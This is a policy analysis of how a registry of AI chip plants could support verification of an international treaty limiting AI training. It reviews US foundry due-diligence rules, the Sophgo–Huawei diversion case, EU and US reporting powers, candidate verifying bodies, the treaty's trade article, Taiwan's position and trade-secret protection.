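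The count would start with the largest clusters. The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The table compares the deadlines for finding clusters with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach that limit.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline after the treaty takes effect | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
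| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | About 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match the time available, but they leave almost no margin for larger clusters. A cluster with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate the large clusters before the treaty takes effect. Several small clusters working together could also reach the limit sooner than the times listed in the table.

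Satellites would help mainly with the first deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on its small building. A cluster of 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. To find these smaller clusters, the verifier would have to rely mostly on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. All of this assumes the owner has not tried to hide the cluster.

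The verifier also needs a baseline count of chip-making machines, and there does not seem to be a public one. ASML's sales records should account for the few hundred EUV machines. DUV machines are harder to count because ASML and Nikon have sold thousands over several decades, and many have changed hands. The suppliers could list every machine by serial number and original buyer, and current owners could declare where each one is now. Inspectors would then use resale and servicing records to trace the machines that no one declared, starting with those capable of making AI chips.

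## Existing laws that come closest to a registration duty

Several governments already collect some of the information that a production registry would contain. The United States requires foundries to report certain customers and the number of AI chips sold to them, and its officials can compel firms to answer surveys about their plants. The European Union maps its chip industry, mostly with voluntary help from companies.

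### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

An earlier restriction on TSMC helps explain the American rules for foundries. Since September 2020, US export controls have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The controls apply to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, because they also cover goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a logic die that TSMC had made. Reuters reported that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

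Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), cites government officials who put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Two million dies would be enough for a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each, before losses in packaging. If about sixty dies fit on a wafer, two million would require some 33,000 wafers, which a fab processing 20,000 a month could produce in less than two months.

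A registry that listed only plants would not have prevented this. TSMC's fabs were publicly known, and TSMC could have truthfully declared every wafer, die and reject, with a material balance of zero and Sophgo listed as the customer. The false information entered the supply chain when the designer placed its order. To detect it, a verifier would have needed to know on whose behalf Sophgo was ordering, or to follow the dies to the packaging plant and see whose chips they went into.

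### The presumption about advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, and foundries had to comply from the end of that month. In its explanation of the rule, BIS (2025) describes Chinese companies obtaining chips through intermediaries and shell companies, and warns that a designer might misstate a chip's performance to the foundry. It does not name Sophgo or Huawei. Also in January 2025, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, its register of firms that need a licence to receive American technology.

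In 2023, BIS had tried a weaker check, telling foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Even foundries that did their own packaging might not know a chip's performance, because it is hard to judge from design files and some contracts forbade them to analyse those files.

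The 2025 rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or OSAT wants to export an advanced logic chip, or transfer it to someone else in the same country, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption as follows:

1. The foundry looks at its own process. The presumption applies if it made the die at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips.
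2. It checks who designed the chip. If BIS counts the designer as "approved" or "authorized", the designer's datasheet or written statement can show that the chip is below the performance limits.
3. For any other designer, the foundry checks who packages the chip. The packager can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but only if it is an approved OSAT, or the foundry itself working outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
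4. If none of this works, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip, which requires a licence for any destination in the world.

Actual AI chips, such as Nvidia's, cannot use these routes and need a licence or a licence exception. One exception allows transfers to private companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage, provided that the chip's designer is approved or authorized. This lets a foundry send Nvidia's dies to a packaging plant without asking BIS each time.

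**The transistor count** is an estimate. The simpler of the two methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security allows is:

*approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area*

The first figure is the highest density the manufacturing process can achieve, so the result may be well above the true number. In borderline cases, the foundry can instead run standard design software on the chip's layout file. The count for a finished chip is the total across all the advanced logic dies in the package.

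A die of 150 square millimetres, made on a process that fits 150 million transistors per square millimetre, counts as 22.5 billion transistors. A chip with one such die is under the 30 billion limit. A package with two has 45 billion and is over it, although it would not have triggered the 2023 warning. On a seven-nanometre process with an assumed density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, any die larger than about 333 square millimetres exceeds the limit. Huawei's AI dies are well above that size, so an order like Sophgo's would have needed a licence under the 2025 rule.

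BIS chose these measures because someone other than the customer can check them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it and the OSAT can work out the transistor count together. A production registry could use the same approach to define an AI chip.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The wording omits 2028. One paragraph of the text published in February 2025 also applies the presumption to chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, evidently the reverse of what BIS meant.

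### Approved and authorized companies

The rule came with two published lists. The first contains 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Broadcom, as well as less obvious companies such as Boeing and the payments company Block. The second contains 24 approved OSATs, including Amkor and ASE. It also includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which both make and package chips.

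These are lists of companies, so they do not show where any plant is. The application to join one is much closer to a registry entry. A designer or OSAT must give:

- all its physical addresses
- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces
- the advanced chips it expects to design, assemble, test or package, with their performance and intended uses
- a description of how it will keep records
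- a signed promise to comply and to allow on-site reviews by US officials.

A committee of several US agencies reviews the application. It considers the company's compliance record, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion, and may decide to send officials to visit before approval. Approved companies must promptly report any material change, and the agencies can suspend or revoke their status. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country cannot apply.

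The original members may never have supplied all this. BIS says it identified the first OSATs itself, vetted them using public sources and other information available to the government, and planned to contact them after listing them. A registry that began this way would have its most important entries from the first day, but they would be based on what officials already believed about the firms.

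**Authorized designers** are a middle category of companies that BIS has not yet vetted. A designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and have no ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes to BIS. The status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, only designers that had applied for approval would keep it, and they would lose it 180 days after applying.

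### What foundries report

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, foundries report on the AI chips they make for authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips and they deal with many more designers and OSATs, which is also the reason for registering bottlenecks.

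The foundry must also attach a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some cover signs of a shell company, such as a missing website, an invalid address or a phone number from the wrong country. Others are about whether the order is too large for a company of that size, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination, and whether any company in the designer's corporate family has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. If the foundry answers "yes" to any question and cannot explain why, it must investigate before the sale.

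A production registry that asked only for the customer's name would benefit from a similar form. But most of the questions rely on public records and the customer's own answers, and a well-prepared front company could have a working website and a plausible telephone number. Answers about ownership and senior staff are harder to fake, though a front company could get past those questions too by using a nominee owner.

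A larger gap for counting chips is that foundries do not have to report sales to approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. The reports therefore leave out most of the world's AI chips, so nobody could use them to work out how many AI chips TSMC made last quarter. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to watch unfamiliar customers, since BIS has already vetted the large ones.

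### From enforcement doubts to the November 2026 rule

In the same week as the foundry rule, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. The foundry rule relied on this licence requirement and amended exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it then remained unclear which parts of that rule were still valid.

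The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) confirmed in its mid-year review that the foundry rule's due diligence requirements remained in effect. But BIS was slow to complete the planned move to a single list of vetted designers. A few days before the April deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told S&P Global that designers in allied countries could carry on without worrying that their status would expire after 180 days.

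An agency that needed eight more months for applications on this scale might struggle to assess monthly declarations from every AI chip plant. The comparison is imperfect because deciding whether to trust a company takes more judgement than checking a form, but a new verifier would have to do both.

BIS issued its next major rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Most of it concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. For foundries and OSATs, the main change concerns chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry could ship such a chip without an AI chip licence if the foundry or an approved OSAT attested to a low transistor count. The new rule restricts that option.

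Lawyers differ on how far the restriction goes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips whenever the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster is more specific, explaining that the routes a foundry or OSAT loses depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Israeli designers, for example, cannot become authorized because Israel is outside the eligible country groups, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

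South Korea's *Electronic Times* reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) that the restriction closes a fast track that foundries used for designers in third countries. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies there. Even an accurate transistor count gives no information about the customer.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule also requires foreign foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This comes closest to the check needed in the Sophgo case, but the foundry still does the checking and has a commercial reason to accept the order.

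Under the rule, approved or authorized designer status remains the main way to overcome the presumption, and foundries keep the exception for sending AI chips to other companies for production. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the details.

### The EU's map of the chip industry

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, requires the European Commission and the member states to map the EU's semiconductor sector, including its dependence on foreign suppliers and its likely bottlenecks. The Commission also develops early-warning indicators for shortages, and member states watch for signs of trouble in their own countries.

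As part of this work, each member state identifies the "key market actors" on its territory, considering how many other EU companies depend on a firm, the firm's share of the EU or world market, whether customers have alternatives, and how much damage an interruption would cause. ASML would be an obvious candidate. These criteria resemble the tests for a bottleneck described earlier, but they are meant to prevent supply interruptions. A company that makes ordinary chips for every European car factory might matter more under the act than a small plant that packages AI chips.

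The mapping gives the Commission little power over companies. The Commission works from public and commercial data and can ask firms for information, but they may decline. Firms must answer only once the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has formally declared a crisis. The Commission can then demand information about production capabilities, capacity and the main causes of disruption. If a company deliberately or negligently supplies false information in response, the Commission can fine it up to €300,000, a trivial sum for a large chip maker.

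Under one provision, if a non-EU country asks an EU company for information about its chip business during a crisis, the company must tell the Commission, which can then ask for similar information. An international verifier could expect the same reaction from governments that don't want a foreign body to know more about their industries than they do.

The Commission opened a consultation in September 2025 on revising the act. The most useful revision for a production registry would be a standing duty to report capacity, so that the Commission would not have to wait for a shortage to get this information. However, Europe makes few AI chips, so such a duty would reveal most about equipment makers.

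### Compulsory surveys in the United States

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government stronger powers. Officials can require a company to supply information, keep records and open its books and premises to inspection. Refusal can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. BIS uses these powers to survey industries that matter to national defence, and it could in principle ask every chip plant in the United States for its address, machines, output and customers.

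The government came close to compelling disclosure during the chip shortage of 2021. The Commerce Department asked chip makers and their customers for details of inventories, orders and sales. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel companies that refused. TSMC replied but said it had not disclosed data about specific customers, the kind of data that would matter most in a case like Sophgo's.

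In 2024, BIS surveyed American companies about their use of older chips. Reuters later reported the Commerce Department's finding that half of US companies did not know where their chips came from. A legal duty to answer doesn't help if the respondent has never collected the information. This is another reason for whoever runs a production registry to question the factories, which know what they made, before the buyers.

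President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the same act to require reports from companies that trained very large AI models or owned large computing clusters. BIS proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024. The proposal concerned computing clusters and would have worked more like an ownership registry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. A new president can easily end a reporting duty that rests on an executive order. The survey powers themselves also expire unless Congress keeps extending them.

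### How these laws compare with a production registry

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What officials check | What a production registry would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foundry reports | Foundries report sales to authorized designers to BIS every quarter | The foundry vets the designer, and BIS can follow up | Chips for approved designers, output by plant, yields and stocks |
| US approved lists | Designers and OSATs that want approval apply to BIS | Ownership and compliance record, sometimes with a site visit | Regular production figures |
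| EU mapping | Companies may answer requests from the Commission | The Commission can compare answers with public and commercial data | A duty to answer, and inspections |
| EU crisis requests | Companies must answer the Commission once the Council declares a crisis | The Commission can fine companies for false answers | Reporting in normal times |
| US industrial surveys | Selected companies must answer BIS | Officials can inspect records and premises | Continuous reporting, and plants abroad |

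The American foundry reports would need the fewest changes to become something like a production registry. For example, BIS could end the exemption for approved designers, ask for separate figures from each fab, and require OSATs to report how many finished AI chips they ship. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced logic for AI chips, so ending the exemption alone would give BIS a figure for most of the world's production. BIS would still need inspections and memory makers' figures to check the reports.

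Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies that want a more lenient review of their AI chip sales to China must certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. To check this, BIS would have to know how much suitable capacity each foundry has and whose chips it is making.

Even a much expanded American system would miss SMIC's production in China, because SMIC has no reason to send BIS quarterly reports and American officials cannot inspect its fabs. The Defense Production Act also restricts publication of confidential survey answers, so an international verifier could not assume that the US government would share them. Other countries would have little reason to trust totals that they could not check themselves.

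## Who the international verifier could be, and why states would join

To trust the totals in a production registry, other governments will want a say in who checks them. The four main candidates are a national agency acting through export controls, a club of chip-producing states, an arrangement in which the United States and China inspect each other's plants, and a treaty organisation like the IAEA. None of these registers AI chip plants today, so the table's entries are extrapolations from how similar bodies work.

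| Verifier | Who appoints inspectors | Who sees declarations | What follows a false declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Its own government | That government, and perhaps its legislature | Fines, prosecution or loss of access to the country's technology |
| Producers' club | Each member, for plants on its territory | Members, as far as they agree to share | Penalties under the member's own law |
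| US–China arrangement | Each country, for plants in the other | Both governments | Talks in a joint commission, then retaliation or withdrawal |
| Treaty organisation | Its director, though states can refuse individual inspectors | Its staff, under confidentiality rules | A report to its governing board, then perhaps to the UN Security Council |

### Strengths and weaknesses of the four

A national agency would be the quickest choice because it already exists. BIS, the American export control agency, can cut a firm off from American technology, a threat TSMC cannot ignore. But BIS also decides who may buy chips, so foreign firms would be reporting their production to an office that could use the figures to block sales to their customers.

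They might also doubt that the figures would stay secret. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. In November a House of Representatives committee released these figures along with numbers for individual buyers, including 150,000 chips for Tencent. A Korean memory maker that sent BIS its monthly output would have to consider that Congress might publish it.

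A club of states could be small, since the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are home to Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, Nikon and all three large HBM makers. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for coordinated controls: CoCom, through which Western countries restricted exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology. Neither has had its own inspectors, and member governments have checked their own exporters instead.

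This caused trouble for CoCom in the 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines suitable for making quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials they were a simpler model. CoCom had no power to punish the company. Japan prosecuted it, but the US Congress thought the penalties too light and imposed sanctions. A chip club would do better with joint inspection teams, because governments are reluctant to find fault with their most valuable exporters. It would also need a small secretariat to hold the data for each plant, because South Korea would not want the United States, where SK Hynix's competitor Micron is based, to see SK Hynix's yields.

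Mutual inspection by the United States and China would include China, which a club leaves out. The two governments could copy the American–Soviet arms treaties, under which each side sent its own inspectors. But most of the important plants are in neither country. American inspectors could visit SMIC and CXMT, and Chinese inspectors could visit TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but the deal would not cover TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or the memory plants in South Korea.

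Third countries have taken part in arms control inspections before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered American missiles based in Western Europe, so Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to the bases. But no outside body had the authority to settle disputes under the treaty. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

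A treaty organisation would have the best claim to neutrality, but it would take a long time to set up. Negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, but it did not take effect until 1997. An organisation modelled on the IAEA would also have little power over the United States and China, the countries that matter most here, because both can veto Security Council action.

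### How the draft treaty combines them

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the last two forms. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would run the monitoring. An Executive Council would oversee this body, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would appoint the director-general for four years and set and fund the budget. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto anything the technical body does.

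The United States and China would also keep their own verification programmes, built on their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it collects, unfiltered. Each could therefore check the other's plants without trusting the technical body's conclusions, but every other member would know that its declarations went straight to both governments.

If one member suspected another of a false declaration, it would notify that country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which might include destroying chips.

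Members could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host and the requesting country would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

The council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. This is the draft's weak point, because China could block an inspection of SMIC and the United States could block one of TSMC's Arizona plant. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. That rule would strengthen the draft, though it might not help much in practice, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's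 first 25 years.

### Article VI: production and trade

Article VI of the draft covers chip production. The technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips, from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly. New chips would stay under monitoring until they were installed in a declared data centre. If the technical body could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was possible. The article leaves the exact definition of a plant and the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

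The article then sets rules for trade, which differ by product and buyer:

| Product | Sale to or within a member state | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

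The last column sets a presumption of denial for sales to non-members, which leaves room for exceptions. It is not a complete ban, though people often summarise it as one, and MIRI's notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe a similar article that way. The third row covers more than AI chips, because the draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. That includes most processors for phones and laptops.

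The rule on equipment is the strictest because a fab outlasts the chips it makes. The council would assess the risk of the buyer diverting a machine or leaving the treaty. The rule also applies within countries, so an American toolmaker would need China's consent to supply an Intel fab in Arizona if the fab made AI chips. China could also hold up ASML's sales to Samsung. It is hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying this, or Beijing agreeing that Chinese toolmakers need American permission to supply SMIC.

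The boundary between the second and third rows is also unclear. The draft defines AI chip equipment by its use, but many of the same machines make phone processors. A member could buy a lithography machine for phone chips without restriction and later use it to make AI chips. To prevent this, the annex would have to list machines by what they can do.

The council could also limit total production of AI chips each year, while allowing for the replacement of old chips and modest growth. The limit is meant to stop any member from building up so much capacity that it could leave and quickly develop dangerous AI.

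If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on new AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that a ban would reduce the risk of diversion but give up the chips' benefits. Even a complete ban would require a list of chip plants, because inspectors would still have to visit them to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

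### A registry that leaves trade alone

Al Ramiah and colleagues separate the registry from the restrictions by sorting their measures into three groups. The traceability group contains the registry, component tracking, and identity checks on buyers. The regulatory group contains export controls and production quotas. The third group contains limits built into the hardware. They compare the groups to the legs of a tripod and expect the system to fail if one is missing.

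Registration alone would not require a firm to get permission to sell its chips. The consequences would come from other rules that use the same data. For example, a licensing office could compare a buyer's application with the declared shipments, and a regulator that found undeclared chips could seize them or fine the owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues liken the process to taxation, in which one set of rules defines what people owe, another governs collection, and audits catch those who paid too little.

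Separating the registry from controls on machine sales makes it easier for a cautious government to start, because it could list its fabs without accepting a foreign veto over those sales. But the registry would then offer members nothing that non-members lacked, so states would need another reason to join. Firms would also know that the list could become the basis for quotas a few years later.

### Who would gain by joining

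The rewards in Article VI would work best on countries that buy AI chips but don't make them. Such a country has no fabs for inspectors to visit, so this article would require little of it as a member, while staying out could mean losing access to both AI chips and other advanced chips. The draft would still let non-members rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that members could also end this access if necessary.

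The choice would be harder for countries with large chip industries. Joining would preserve their access to machines and customers, but a production limit could be very expensive for them. The Epoch AI estimates cited earlier imply that the world will have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, nearly 34 million of them added this year. If chips last about five years, replacing a fifth of the stock each year would take about 10 million. A limit slightly above that would cut current production by more than half, and Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the loss.

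China would have the least use for the main reward. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying Chinese firms have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy, because China is trying to build its own supply chain. Bessent has a political interest in this account, and Nvidia and AMD's applications to sell more than 3.4 million chips suggest the sellers expected strong demand. Still, a government that wants to replace foreign chips will not concede much for the right to import them.

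Machines would tempt China much more, since lithography is its worst bottleneck. But the draft treats machines as the most dangerous thing to sell, and the United States could block every sale. Article VIII would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that the two articles together could leave SMIC permanently behind TSMC.

China could also gain because the draft would ban very large training runs everywhere, making America's lead in chips matter less, and would give Chinese officials data from American plants and data centres. The United States would receive the same kind of data about the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. Whether either government would value this enough to join depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks advanced AI is. Scher and colleagues accept that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.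 They expect other countries to follow if the two largest powers take the lead, and propose economic sanctions and visa bans against those that refuse.

### Joining, building and leaving

A state could also join to get chipmaking machines, use them to build a chip industry and then withdraw. North Korea is a rough parallel. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, separated plutonium while a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

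Scher and colleagues worry about this more than about stockpiling, and the illustrative figures used earlier show why. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, with sixty dies per wafer and a 70 per cent yield, makes 840,000 working dies a month, enough for 420,000 two-die chips. If a departing state switched the whole fab to AI chips, it could make about five million in a year. If a state had only imported chips, its stock would shrink as they wore out.

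The fab would still depend on outside suppliers. Those 420,000 chips would need nearly 3.4 million memory stacks a month, and the machines would need parts and engineers from suppliers in countries that had stayed in the treaty. A state that made its own memory and trained its own engineers could last much longer. This again makes China the hardest case, because its chip industry is designed to survive without foreign help.

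Members could penalize states that leave. American agreements on nuclear cooperation usually give the United States the right to demand its equipment back if the other country ends international safeguards. A chip treaty could include a similar clause, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and would be hard to retrieve from an unwilling government. Refusing to supply spare parts would be more practical. The production registry would also help by showing which members were adding capacity faster than their declared needs could explain.

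### Taiwan

Any of these arrangements would have to include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI logic dies. A national agency would have the least difficulty, because American export rules already bind TSMC. A club could also admit Taiwan, which belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". A treaty organisation linked to the United Nations could not accept it as a member.

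The IAEA has worked around this problem for more than half a century. Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the NSC, says American inspectors first checked the island's nuclear material under a 1955 agreement. A three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA then transferred the job to the IAEA. The regulator dates that agreement to 1964, while the IAEA published *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) in March 1972, a few months after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the IAEA's newer, stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters. A chip verifier could update its rules for Taiwan in the same way, without reopening the question of the island's status.

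The arrangement also owed much to American pressure. A separate agreement, described in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), placed Taiwan's research reactor under safeguards from October 1969. Taiwan nevertheless pursued a secret weapons programme that involved the reactor. The programme ended in 1988, when one of its senior scientists defected to the United States and the US government made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

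Scher and colleagues propose a similar three-way agreement for chips, or a declaration by Taiwan that it considers itself bound by the treaty. Either would have to solve a problem that the nuclear agreement did not have. Taiwan would not be a member of the treaty, so under Article VI its fabs would face a presumption of denial whenever they ordered new machines. The three-way agreement would need to treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes.

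The more serious problem is that the technical body would pass everything it learned about TSMC's plants to Beijing, including their locations, capacity and yields. Taiwan fears a Chinese invasion and regards TSMC as part of its protection, so it would probably refuse. The technical body could instead employ inspectors from third countries at Taiwanese plants and give the council only monthly totals. China might then object that it could not check the figures for the world's most important fabs, while the United States could get them from TSMC through its export controls. Sealed cameras and wafer counters that both sides had examined beforehand might help, but how to handle data from Taiwan's plants looks like the hardest part of the treaty to negotiate.

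### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, but its announced subjects do not include chip production. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) describes both a discussion of the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for calming serious incidents. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

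The agenda was somewhat clearer by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries planned to share methods for testing AI and to create a direct line for alerts. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent mentioned chips only as something the United States restricts.

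Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the dialogue to produce a system for reporting incidents and nothing as broad as joint governance of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most the relationship would allow. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

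Even the incident channel would need groundwork, and a registry would need something similar. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing the reports on, and probably assign technical staff. For chips, the equivalent would be a national law that makes plants register and a shared definition of an AI chip. The draft treaty proposal suggests starting with transparency measures and adding stricter controls in stages. A modest first step would be to exchange lists of known fabs, without inspections or yield data, which would reveal little that the two countries' intelligence services do not already know.

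## What a registry costs and what it risks

Exchanging fab addresses would do chip makers very little harm, because most are already public. Monthly declarations would also include yields, stock and customers' orders, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets.

### Trade secrets

Yield is sensitive because it determines what a chip costs to make. Suppose a foundry spends $12,000 on a wafer with sixty large dies. At a yield of 70 per cent, each working die costs about $286, and at 50 per cent it costs $400. A customer that learned the true yield would know how far it could push the price down.

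The US Commerce Department's 2021 request for supply-chain data is the closest thing to a trial of such declarations. According to Caixin Global (2021), the department wanted to find possible hoarding and measure bottlenecks during the chip shortage. It asked where firms had their products made and packaged, how long each stage took, and what share of sales went to each product's three largest customers. The specimen declaration would also include most of this information.

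The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) replied that contracts often require chip makers to keep customers' names secret and that production levels are proprietary. It warned that disclosure could be "extremely damaging". TSMC left customer data out of its response. Micron, Western Digital and the Taiwanese foundry UMC also answered before the deadline, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The two large South Korean memory makers planned to leave out detailed information, according to two sources cited by FX Empire. Taiwan's government promised to support its companies against "unreasonable requests", according to Gadgets 360 (2021).

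The US Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its voluntary request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, including some from nearly every major producer. The department praised their quality in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that in a few instances it "didn't really get what we needed" (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). Officials planned to approach those companies one by one. A voluntary request, even one backed by a threat, seems enough to make companies return a form but not to make them share customer data, which a verifier would need to follow parts between plants.

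Aggregation is the simplest way to protect individual firms' answers. The Commerce Department, for example, reported that buyers' median stock of scarce chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. With 150 respondents, no one could work out a single firm's answer from the median.

AI chips have so few producers that even industry totals could reveal a lot about individual companies' output. If the verifier published total HBM output, SK Hynix could subtract its own production and learn the combined output of Samsung and Micron. For advanced logic, the total would be close to TSMC's own output. If TSMC makes 90 per cent of the dies, total production is only 11 per cent higher than TSMC's.

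The verifier could round the totals, but this would make them less useful to anyone checking its work. Rounding a total of about 5 million chips to the nearest 100,000 can change it by up to 50,000, which is the number of chips missing in the first example of a registry check.

**Tiered access** would give different people different parts of the data. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already sorts its confidential information into three levels. An illustrative version for chips might look like this:

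| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Address and type of each plant | The public |
| Monthly output of each country | Member governments |
| Output, stock and shipments of each plant | A small group of the verifier's staff |
| Yields, layouts and wafer records | Inspectors, only while at the plant |

Member governments would have to trust the staff who see the last two rows. The MIRI draft treaty would instead give the United States and China all the information. Even the second row would reveal a lot about Taiwan, because TSMC accounts for most of the national total.

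**Cryptographic commitments** could reduce how much anyone has to see. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the plant hands over now and opens later. The plant takes a record *m*, adds a long random number *r* and computes:

*c = H(m, r)*

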